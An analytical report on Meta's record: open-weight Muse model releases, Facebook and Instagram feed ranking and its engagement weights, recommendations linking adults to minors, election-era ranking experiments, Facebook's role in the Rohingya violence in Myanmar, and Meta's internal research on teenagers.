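Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and Muse Spark Open, an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, has 816 billion. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says Muse Spark Open can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and reported that it met the thresholds in the company's own risk framework.

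The word "US" in that title matters for judging how much the release adds. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) describes Chinese developers as dominant in open-weight models. If one of their models is about as capable, Muse Spark Open gives a would-be attacker little new, except perhaps that it is easier to run at home.

Kitson also reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said Muse Wonder was kept closed because Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. This is a change from the Llama years, though not quite a broken promise. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open source necessary for a good future with AI, but he also said on a podcast that a big enough jump in capabilities might make it unsafe to release a model openly, as Fortune (2025) recounted.

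The change weakens the comparison with Facebook's platform as a guide to how Meta handles its most powerful technology, where the stakes are highest. Facebook opened access to friends' data and took years to close it after problems appeared, whereas Meta withheld Muse Wonder's weights from the start. A prediction based on the Cambridge Analytica episode that Meta would make its most powerful technology available to everyone would have been wrong.

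It is less clear that Meta kept Muse Wonder closed out of caution. Meta plans to earn subscription income from the assistant that the model will power, and giving the model away would help competitors offer the same thing for less. Because keeping it closed served both safety and profit, the decision is weak evidence of what Meta would do if the two conflicted. Opening a weaker model also makes commercial sense, since it draws developers to Meta's technology without giving away the company's best product.

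Meta hasn't promised to open Muse Wonder, but it could do so later, as it did with a version of Muse Spark 1.2. It promised to open that version on 10 August, having announced the model by then, and released the weights on 15 October. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that an independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. If Meta considers opening Muse Wonder, the board would need to ask whether equally capable models are already free to download, and whether defenders have had time to fix the security flaws that such a model can find.

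## How Facebook and Instagram rank what users see

Meta ranks posts on its own servers. It picks the goal, sees the results and can change the system whenever it likes, so ranking is more direct evidence of its choices than anything an app developer did. Cambridge Analytica misused data that Facebook had allowed to leave its platform, and anyone who misuses an open model will also be beyond Meta's control.

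Critics hold ranking partly responsible for the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar and for distress among teenagers. Many argue that a feed built for engagement will favour posts that provoke people. There is fairly good evidence that Facebook's feed did this for some years, but much less evidence that it changed people's politics.

### From a pile of posts to an ordered feed

When someone opens Facebook, there are usually far more new posts than they will read. *Facebook webinar re: January 2018 algorithm changes affecting news publishers*, a set of notes by somebody who attended, describes how the company chose among them:

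1. The system gathers the posts it could show, which Facebook called the inventory. In 2018 these were mainly posts by the user's friends and by publishers.
2. It collects facts about each post and the situation, such as who posted it, when, and what kind of phone the user has.
3. A ranking model estimates how likely this user is to like, share or comment on each post.
4. The system combines the estimates into a score for each post and puts the highest scores at the top.

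In its simplest form, the score is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability) over every reaction that counts

The model estimates the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how much that choice matters. Post A might be a holiday photo that many people like but few discuss, and post B might be an argument about immigration.

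| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts the same as a like | Score if a comment counts 15 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

Post A scores higher when likes and comments have equal weight, but post B scores higher once a comment is worth more than two likes, and much higher when a comment is worth 15. The score doesn't depend on a comment's content, so a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one.

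Facebook's real system had many more terms. For instance, it scored live video higher than recorded video. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, reports that an average post scored a few hundred points and that some scores could reach a billion, which this simple sum could not produce.

### What Facebook counted as meaningful

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its feed around meaningful social interactions (MSI). The weights it gave to different types of interaction became public in 2021 through documents that Frances Haugen copied. CNN's report on the documents, carried by the television station KEYT, lists most of the weights for the first half of 2018, and *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives the range for comments.

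| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Written comment | 15 to 30, depending on length |

MSI also took account of how closely the two people were connected.

Facebook based the weights partly on experiments in which some people's posts received a few extra likes and others' received a few extra comments. Its analysts used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. Comments presumably received so many points because they increased posting the most. Feedback that increases posting keeps Facebook supplied with material. It may also be what users find meaningful, but the experiments didn't measure that.

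Zuckerberg said publicly that the meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric would favour personal connections, according to Gizmodo, which later published several of the internal documents. Presenters in a webinar cited research on mood and told publishers to expect less public content in the feed, because an interaction between two people would count for more than one between a person and a page. Internal documents add a commercial reason. CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes charts of declining engagement and a plan that the company then drew up quickly in December 2017. Both reasons could be sincere, since someone can believe that people are happier when they talk to their friends and also want them to do more of it on Facebook.

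Complaints began within the year. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the new feed rewarded divisive material. He gave the example of a BuzzFeed post about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, according to leaked documents reported by The Wall Street Journal (2021). The post drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble spreading. Although Peretti had another reason to complain, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook traffic and the change was supposed to reduce publishers' share of the feed, his example is what one would expect from the weights.

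Political parties made a similar complaint. In a 2019 internal report, Facebook's researchers recorded that parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India blamed the change for forcing them to "skew negative" to get engagement, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. The complaint is more credible because parties in several different political systems made it and because it described a cost to their own reputations, although politicians have a motive to blame an algorithm for their own negative campaigns.

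The weight on emoji reactions is easier to judge because Facebook studied it. In 2017 the company began counting each reaction as five likes, on the theory that a reaction signalled a stronger emotional impression than a like (Nieman Lab, 2021). In November 2019 an internal study found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content than on other political and health posts. A report reproduced by Canal Meio quotes the study and describes staff who wanted to stop giving every reaction the same weight.

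They eventually got their way. By September 2020 a reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, and "angry" was worth 0. Engagement didn't fall, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short commentary on the press coverage. This complicates the version of the argument from Meta's record that rests on incentives. If the weight on anger brought in no extra engagement, Facebook wasn't profiting from it and could have dropped it years earlier. The delay looks more like caution about changing a metric the company cared about, or inattention, than a decision to put profit ahead of civility.

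Facebook defended MSI in 2021 and blamed partisan divisions on history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The divisions are certainly older than Facebook, but Facebook could still have widened them.

### From friends' posts to recommended videos

MSI suited a feed of posts by people the user knew, but such posts are now a small part of what Meta shows. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly, partly because Meta's apps had become so much like TikTok and YouTube. Reason Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission fails to convince judge that Meta monopolizes social media* reports trial figures showing that in January 2025, users spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends.

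Most of the rest went to what the judge called unconnected content, videos that AI systems pick from accounts the user may not know. Meta added Reels, its short-video format, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and Reels became the most-used part of Facebook, according to PPC Land. Meta wanted the court to see its apps this way because their resemblance to TikTok helped it win. The figures are also almost two years old, and if the trend has continued, friends now account for even less.

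The move to Reels gives the ranking model more influence over what people see. When the posts it could choose from came mostly from friends and publishers a user followed, that limited what it could put at the top. With Reels, it can draw on videos from strangers all over the world. It can also learn from people who never like or comment, because watching a video to the end is a signal too.

The leaked weight of five points for an angry reaction is therefore good evidence about decisions Facebook made between 2017 and 2020, but it doesn't describe what Instagram shows teenagers today. The emphasis on engagement has lasted longer than the leaked weights. An internal presentation from June 2023, which came out in a New Mexico lawsuit over children's safety, stated that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".

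### Recommending children's accounts to adults

Meta also uses such predictions to suggest accounts to follow or befriend. In August 2026, a judge in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ruled on the part of the New Mexico case that had not gone to a jury. The court found in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that Meta's systems recommend vulnerable children's accounts to adult sexual predators, and predators' accounts to children, when the systems predict that this will lead to engagement.

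The system looks at the accounts someone already follows and suggests similar ones. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that ranking had become better at connecting people with what interests them. Arturo Béjar, the former engineering director, pointed out that this works equally well for a man whose interest is young girls. The system can suggest girls' accounts to him without anybody at Meta intending it.

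Meta had tested for the problem in June 2019. Its staff found that people who followed minors' accounts got recommendations for similar accounts and saw photos of teenagers on Instagram's Explore page. Teenagers owned 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual purposes.

That figure can be compared with teenagers' share of Instagram users. Meta's data for New Mexico in March 2024 showed about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 and about 1.03 million adults, so teenagers made up 16% of the total. If their share was roughly the same across Instagram in 2019, random recommendations would have produced a figure of about 16%, and the system was recommending teenagers to groomers more often than chance would. The comparison is crude because it uses data from one state and a later year. But a safe system would have recommended almost no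 teenagers to these adults, so even 16% would have been terrible.

The judgment also quotes an October 2020 chat message in which an employee blamed the "People You May Know" feature for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. That figure may be one person's recollection, so the test is better evidence of what Meta knew. It shows that by the middle of 2019 some staff had measured the problem and written it down.

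### Whether ranking changes people's politics

The complaints about MSI concern what the feed promoted. To find out whether the feed changed anyone's views, researchers have to alter some users' feeds at random and compare those users' views with everyone else's.

Meta allowed several such experiments around the 2020 US election, in partnership with outside academics. In the best known, the political scientist Andy Guess and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Iyer (2023) sets out the results in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and more on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Posts from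 politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of what they saw to 48.1%.

The researchers found no significant change in participants' views on issues, their knowledge of the news, whether they voted, or their affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

Other experiments in the project had similar results. One team removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which reduced the political news they saw but did not affect polarisation. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for users in a study of 23,377 people, and none of eight measures of political attitudes changed. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that showing people about 70% less content from sources that repeatedly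 published misinformation also had no measurable effect on attitudes. The average user had seen little of this content to begin with.

These experiments are the best evidence in Meta's favour on this question, but Meta was involved in them. Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the partnership, concluded that the company had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, although he also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

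Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) challenged the Guess study in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election, some of them to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that the study didn't report them. The ordinary ranked feed that the study compared with a chronological one was therefore unusual for part of the experiment. Using a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment.

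A rough calculation gives an idea of what that could mean. The Guess study found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so for every 100 such items in the chronological feed there were about 59 in the ranked feed. If the emergency measures had reduced the ranked figure by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them:

59.1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78

Ranking would then have reduced untrustworthy content by about 22%, roughly half the published effect. The true correction could be quite different because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, the measures covered only part of the experiment, and the exact dates of most of them are still secret.

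Bagchi and colleagues seriously weaken the claim that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation. They weaken the finding on polarisation less, because they didn't re-measure it. A chronological feed might still have compared better with Facebook's usual feed than with the cleaned-up one.

Switching a ranking system off may also be a poor way to find out what it has already done. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's involvement. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Users who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one didn't change their views, much as in the Meta study. But users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one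 became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable.

The ranked feed had led some of these users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following such accounts after ranking was turned off. If Facebook works similarly, an experiment that only turns ranking off would miss an effect that built up over years. But the X findings may not apply to Facebook. People who had picked the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, may be easier to influence than those who had stayed with the default, and X has a different owner and mix of content. Even on X, ranking had no significant effect on affective polarisation in either direction.

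Experiments that target hostile posts have had more success in changing how people feel about the other party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hatred or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024). The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties changed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

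Ranking for engagement seems to select divisive posts. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users how individual tweets made them feel about each political side. Tweets picked by the engagement algorithm made them feel better about their own side and worse about the other than tweets from a chronological feed did. The paper does not establish whether those reactions last.

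None of these experiments could test the complaint that the political parties made to Facebook in 2019. The parties said they had changed what they posted because the feed rewarded attacks. If every party becomes nastier, the experimental and comparison groups both see nastier posts, so comparing them won't detect the change. Milli and colleagues raise this limitation about the Guess study.

The Guess study also tested the feed at a favourable time for Facebook. When the study began in September 2020, Facebook had already cut the weight on emoji reactions, and Reels had not yet launched on Facebook. The study is good evidence that switching off that version of ranking for three months didn't make Americans less polarised, but it can't show what MSI did in 2018 or what recommended videos do now.

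### What else a feed could aim for

Meta chose to rank for engagement when it could have chosen other goals. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms who testified in the New Mexico case, explained that such systems optimise for whatever goals their developers set. He suggested that Meta could give more weight to safety, well-being or education, ask users more often what they value, and rely less on impulsive behaviour as a guide to what they want. Meta could also judge changes over longer periods. He found that it commonly relied on very short experiments, which favour anything that gets an immediate reaction.

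The judge accepted that engagement is not the only possible goal. But Narayanan's list contains only proposals, and a company could fairly ask what they would cost and whether they would work.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, most participants got one of five alternative rankings. One raised compassionate and well-reasoned posts and lowered insults and outrage. Another inserted news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

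Across all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. This change is tiny on that scale, but the gap has grown by about the same amount every two and a half years in the United States. The alternative rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of two rankings, one that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, so a single weak result could easily be due to chance, but the effect is close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues had found.

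The alternative rankings reduced time on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day per person and increased time on X by about 19 seconds. A loss of 22 seconds would matter to a company that sells advertising, and the effect may be different on phones, where most people use these apps. But the loss was far smaller than the drop in use caused by the chronological feed. Critics can therefore argue that Meta had less drastic options than abandoning ranking, though Meta can reply that the gains from these alternatives were also small.

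The New Mexico judgment connects this history to AI only once, where the judge extends the finding about harmful engagement to Meta's chatbots, citing Brian Levine, an expert on child exploitation. As the judge describes it, Levine's testimony was about how adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots for sexualised conversations, and about the danger to users under 18. To argue that the chatbots use the same mechanism as the feed, a critic would also need evidence that Meta trained them to maximise engagement.

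## Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar

The most serious charge against Facebook's ranking concerns the violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in largely Buddhist Myanmar. In August 2017 the army began an operation that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. UN investigators later conservatively estimated that 10,000 people had died. ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide during that operation. The case was against Myanmar, so the ruling doesn't decide whether Meta shares the blame.

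### How Facebook became the internet in Myanmar

Under military rule, few people in Myanmar could get online. As late as 2013, a SIM card could cost more than $200. Two foreign phone companies began selling service in 2014, and the price fell to about $1.50. Millions of people who had never used email or a search engine bought smartphones.

Facebook became available in Myanmar in 2011. Two Rohingya women who later sued Meta allege that it made deals with phone companies to preload the app on handsets. By 2018, an estimated 20 million of the country's 50 million people used Facebook, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). Most of them got their news there.

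Violence between Buddhists and Muslims broke out in Rakhine, the Rohingya's home state, in June 2012 and displaced about 140,000 people over the following months. In July 2014 the nationalist monk Ashin Wirathu helped spread a false rape accusation against a Muslim teashop owner on Facebook, and two people died in riots in the city of Mandalay. The authorities imposed a curfew and blocked Facebook, and the riots subsided. Rohingya militants attacked security posts in October 2016 and August 2017, and each time the army responded with a campaign against Rohingya villages.

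### The warnings, and who could read Burmese

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) reports that local activists repeatedly warned Facebook between 2012 and 2017. Several foreigners working on Myanmar say they also warned people with some authority at the company. In November 2013 Aela Callan, a documentary maker, raised the problem of hate speech with Elliot Schrage, who ran Facebook's communications and public policy. Matt Schissler, an aid worker, described dehumanising posts to Facebook staff on a call in March 2014. In a talk at Facebook's headquarters in May 2015, David Madden, who had founded a technology centre in Yangon, compared the company's possible role in Myanmar to that of radio in the Rwandan genocide.

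In mid-2014, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking content reviewer for Myanmar, based in Dublin. The investigative reporter Steve Stecklow found that it had two in early 2015. It had more than 60 by June 2018 and close to 100 by that November. Myanmar had 20 million users, so 60 reviewers meant about one for every 330,000. Much of the hiring came after the army's campaign of 2017.

In September 2017, chain messages on Messenger, Facebook's chat app, warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack them, and warned Muslims of the same from Buddhists. Zuckerberg later said in an interview that Facebook's systems had detected the problem. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter in April 2018 that they had found the messages themselves and alerted Facebook through personal contacts, more than four days after the messages began to circulate. Zuckerberg apologised for not making their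 role clear.

### Why the software didn't make up for it

Computers store letters as numbers, and most of the world uses a shared standard called Unicode. Most phones in Myanmar used a local alternative called Zawgyi, which assigns some of the same numbers to different letters. Text typed in one system appears garbled in the other. A classifier (software that separates permitted posts from forbidden ones) will therefore misread Zawgyi posts if it was trained on Unicode text.

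Facebook's translation tool was also poor. Stecklow found a Burmese post urging people to kill every Muslim they saw, which the tool translated as a remark about not having a rainbow in Myanmar. An English-speaking reviewer who relied on that translation would have left the post up.

That left users to report bad posts, but few did. In August 2018, Facebook blamed its reporting tools, problems displaying Burmese fonts and users' unfamiliarity with its rules. The women suing Meta allege that people couldn't report incitement at all because Facebook lacked a Burmese interface.

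In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook's systems found 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar, and people reported the rest. By the second quarter of 2018, the systems' share had risen to about 52%, according to a Facebook update quoted by Global Voices. Detection had improved, but these figures don't measure how much hate speech Facebook missed.

A company with too few capable reviewers may also remove the wrong posts. Quartz's *In Myanmar, Facebook has now turned into a beast, UN investigators say* recounts that Rohingya activists complained in 2017 that Facebook was censoring them. Some of them were trying to document the army's attacks.

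### What the inquiries found

The UN's Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar investigated the violence as a whole, using hundreds of interviews with victims and witnesses, satellite images and a large collection of public posts. In March 2018 its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018), a phrase critics often repeat. In its more careful written conclusion that August, the mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and its response "slow and ineffective" (quoted in Euronews, 2018). The mission said a thorough independent examination should determine how far Facebook posts had led to actual violence.

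Mission staff also used Facebook's reporting system themselves, after a post called a human rights worker a traitor for cooperating with the UN and commenters called for his death. They reported it four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post broke no rules. They then wrote to an official Facebook address and got no answer. The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the UN Five Separate Times* (2018) describes these attempts. Facebook took the post down weeks later, after the mission found a personal contact at the company. This is a single case, but it happened after months of international criticism, and the people complaining were UN investigators.

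Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy on business and human rights, to carry out the second inquiry, and BSR kept editorial control. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), based on work done between May and September that year, concluded that Facebook hadn't done enough before 2018 to stop people from using it to incite violence. BSR didn't try to measure how much violence had resulted. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that Facebook emphasised a second conclusion, that it was now "taking the right corrective actions". Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on an international law blog, called the report anodyne and disputed press coverage that had treated it as a confession.

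Amnesty International made a much stronger accusation in 2022, claiming that Meta's algorithms and pursuit of profit had "substantially contributed" to the atrocities, in the words of Amnesty International UK. PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022) contrasts this with Meta's account, in which malicious people had misused a neutral platform that was badly moderated. Amnesty interviewed refugees, activists and former Meta staff, and drew on the documents Frances Haugen had copied. These gave it evidence about ranking that neither of the 2018 inquiries had. But much of the internal research it cites is about Facebook's systems in general or about other countries.

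### What Facebook admitted and changed

On the day the UN mission published its conclusions, Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow to act", as Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) records. It also banned the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and the army's television network, and removed dozens of pages and accounts with almost 12 million followers, according to CyberScoop. (Many people presumably followed several of the pages, so the number of individuals was lower.) Facebook banned the army altogether in February 2021, after it seized power in a coup.

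Besides hiring reviewers, Facebook began moving users from Zawgyi to Unicode and improved its reporting tools. It also preserved data from the accounts it had removed, and later began giving some of it to the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar. But when The Gambia, which brought the genocide case, asked an American court for Myanmar officials' posts and messages, Facebook opposed the request on privacy grounds.

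### Did Facebook make the violence worse?

There is very good evidence that the army used Facebook to spread hatred. The UN mission documented posts by military accounts, including one from September 2017 in which Min Aung Hlaing described the "Bengali problem", his term for the Rohingya, as an unfinished job. In 2018 the *New York Times* reported that as many as 700 people had worked on a covert military operation that ran pages seemingly devoted to pop stars and other entertainment, then used them for propaganda. According to a commentary republished by Transcend, the operation lasted for years. Facebook, which could see account data that outsiders couldn't, confirmed much of this.

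Ranking plausibly amplified the hatred, because the feed favoured posts that drew reactions, but there is little direct evidence that it did. The best-known leaked evidence is about the heavy weight that ranking gave to comments, which dates from January 2018, five months after the army's campaign began. More direct evidence comes from an internal document cited by Amnesty, according to which over 70% of the views of one video of Wirathu came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had been watching something else. That was in 2020, two years after Facebook had banned him. This is good evidence that recommendations could promote anti-Rohingya figures in Myanmar, but not of how much they did so in 2017. People forwarded the chain messages of September 2017 to each other, so those messages could spread without ranking.

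Ranking also can't be the whole explanation, since Facebook used much the same system in countries that had no mass violence. The women suing Meta argue that people in Myanmar were unusually vulnerable because they had little experience judging what they read online. The army's propaganda and the lack of moderation seem at least as important.

Facebook has admitted its inaction, but whether faster action would have saved lives is much harder to establish. Soldiers did most of the killing in 2017, and the army could give them orders without Facebook. Myanmar's rulers had also driven out hundreds of thousands of Rohingya in 1978 and again in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed.

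On the other hand, civilians joined in the attacks, and an army may go further when it expects the public to approve. According to LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026), the International Court of Justice held that decades of discrimination and hate speech contributed to the genocidal acts. This supports the link between hatred and violence, but most of those decades came before Facebook. To estimate Facebook's own share, researchers could compare areas that got mobile internet early with similar areas that got it late, or use Facebook's logs to trace who saw which posts. None of the three inquiries did either. Facebook probably made the violence somewhat worse, but nobody can say by how much, and the evidence falls well short of showing that it caused the genocide.

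### The lawsuits and the demands for compensation

The main American lawsuit began in 2021 and sought at least $150 billion on behalf of Rohingya refugees. A district court dismissed it because the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason in *Doe v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* The court relied on Section 230, an American law that protects online companies from liability as publishers of what their users post. It held that recommending posts counts as publishing, even when the company designed the recommendations to maximise engagement.

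At that stage judges assume that the plaintiffs' plausible allegations are true and ask whether the law would give them a remedy, so no court has tested the evidence. The ruling therefore doesn't show that Meta behaved well. All three judges also wrote that their court should reconsider how broadly it reads Section 230. Goldman, a law professor who defends the broad reading, criticises them for this in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*. He points out that the case would fail on the deadline even if Section 230 disappeared.

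The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). The Ninth Circuit was still citing the April ruling on 3 November, when it decided an unrelated sex-trafficking case, *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026). It let the woman in that case pursue her claim that Meta had failed to provide an adequate way to report trafficking, because better reporting tools wouldn't necessarily require Meta to monitor posts. The Rohingya plaintiffs had a similar complaint about the missing Burmese tools, one of Facebook's best-documented failures in Myanmar. But their lawyers had barely argued it on appeal, and the judges treated it as forfeited.

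Young Rohingya refugees in the Bangladeshi camps also asked Meta directly for $1 million for an education project. Facebook refused in February 2021, saying it doesn't directly engage in philanthropy. Amnesty International argues that the money would be a remedy for harm, which Meta owes as a matter of human rights. A day before the genocide ruling, the Myanmar Internet Project called on platforms in *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026) to preserve digital evidence and strengthen moderation in Burmese and the country's minority languages.

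### Growing faster than the capacity to see harm

Facebook could add users in Myanmar without employing anyone who spoke Burmese. Phone companies distributed the app, and a feed that ranks posts by people's reactions works in any language. To notice incitement, Facebook needed people who could read the posts, software that could process the script, and local contacts who could reach someone with the power to act. All of this costs money and takes time, and the company put much of it in place after the worst violence.

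The same gaps made the harm hard for Facebook's staff in California to see. If users can't easily report a post and the software can't read it, the company's figures will show few violations. A manager who sends reviewers wherever the figures look worst will then send hardly any to Myanmar, even if nobody wants the harm. A company could repeat the mistake with a chatbot by launching it in languages in which it has barely tested the safeguards. But the poor figures only partly excuse Facebook, because from at least November 2013 people who knew Myanmar were telling its staff what the figures left out.

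## What Meta's research found about teenagers, and how strong it is

Much of the evidence about teenagers came from Facebook's own researchers, whereas the warnings about Myanmar came mostly from people outside the company. By 2019, the researchers were asking young Instagram users how the app made them feel. The public learned of this work in September 2021, when Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents to Congress and the press. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard working paper, counts 19 studies of teenagers' health among the documents she gave the SEC.

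Meta's research is good evidence that many young teenagers encountered sexual advances, bullying and unwanted nudity on Instagram. It is much weaker evidence that Instagram made them depressed or anxious, although critics often cite it as proof that Meta knew the app was damaging teenagers' mental health. Outside scientists also disagree about whether Instagram has that effect.

### "One in three teen girls"

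The best-known line in the documents is a slide headline from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram harms* gives the size of the survey behind it as 22,410 people in six countries. Very few of them contributed to this figure, because of how the survey worked:

1. Each person answered six yes-or-no questions, picked at random, about whether they had had a particular difficult experience in the past 30 days. It didn't have to involve Instagram.
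2. If they answered yes to any of the six, the survey asked about one of those experiences in more detail.
3. It asked whether Instagram had made that experience better, made it worse or had no effect.

Facebook published the slides later that month, with its own comments, as *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*. Fewer than 150 teenage girls had answered the detailed questions about body image, and all of them had already said they had a problem with it. The "one in three" are a third of these girls, or fewer than 50 people.

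Those girls were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the margin of error would be about 7.5 percentage points either way. Estimating the share of all teenage girls affected would also require knowing how many have body image problems. If half did, the headline figure would fall to about one in six.

Pratiti Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, accused the *Wall Street Journal* of leaving this unclear. But *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) quotes a sentence from the newspaper that does describe the research as about "teen girls who experience the issues". Facebook's own researchers wrote the misleading headline, and the company called such causal language "myopic" in its comments.

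Raychoudhury also published more of the girls' answers. For suicidal thoughts and body image, the last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
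| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

On 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, more girls thought Instagram had helped than thought it had made things worse. Facebook was entitled to point this out, but these answers have the same weaknesses as the one about body image. Fewer than 200 people of all ages answered the detailed questions about suicide and self-harm, so the reassuring 38% comes from even fewer girls. The survey is no better as evidence that Instagram helps girls than as evidence that it hurts them. Either way, girls had to judge how they would have felt without Instagram, which they could hardly know.

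### Feelings that teenagers traced to Instagram

Another study from 2019 combined focus groups of 40 teenagers with a survey of 1,296 teenagers in the United States and 1,309 in Britain. One slide, based on the focus groups, reported that teenagers blamed Instagram unprompted for rising anxiety and depression. Facebook explained that it had recruited people with negative experiences, and that the discussion guide included a question about how social media can play a negative role. Some participants may have blamed Instagram before anyone asked, but 40 teenagers chosen this way can't show how common the view was.

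The survey asked teenagers who had had a troubling feeling in the past month whether it had started on Instagram. The *Journal* reported that among those with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to the app. According to Facebook, its researchers had left out everyone who had problems but said none started on Instagram, and this alone roughly doubled the percentages. Only 16 people in the whole survey said they had suicidal thoughts that started there. Facebook called this about 1% of respondents, though 16 of 2,605 is closer to 0.6%.

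On an app as large as Instagram, even a fraction of 1% could be many teenagers. But the researchers had emailed only users with up-to-date addresses. Facebook warned that the data were too sparse for estimates about teenagers in general, and that warning also applies to its own 1% figure.

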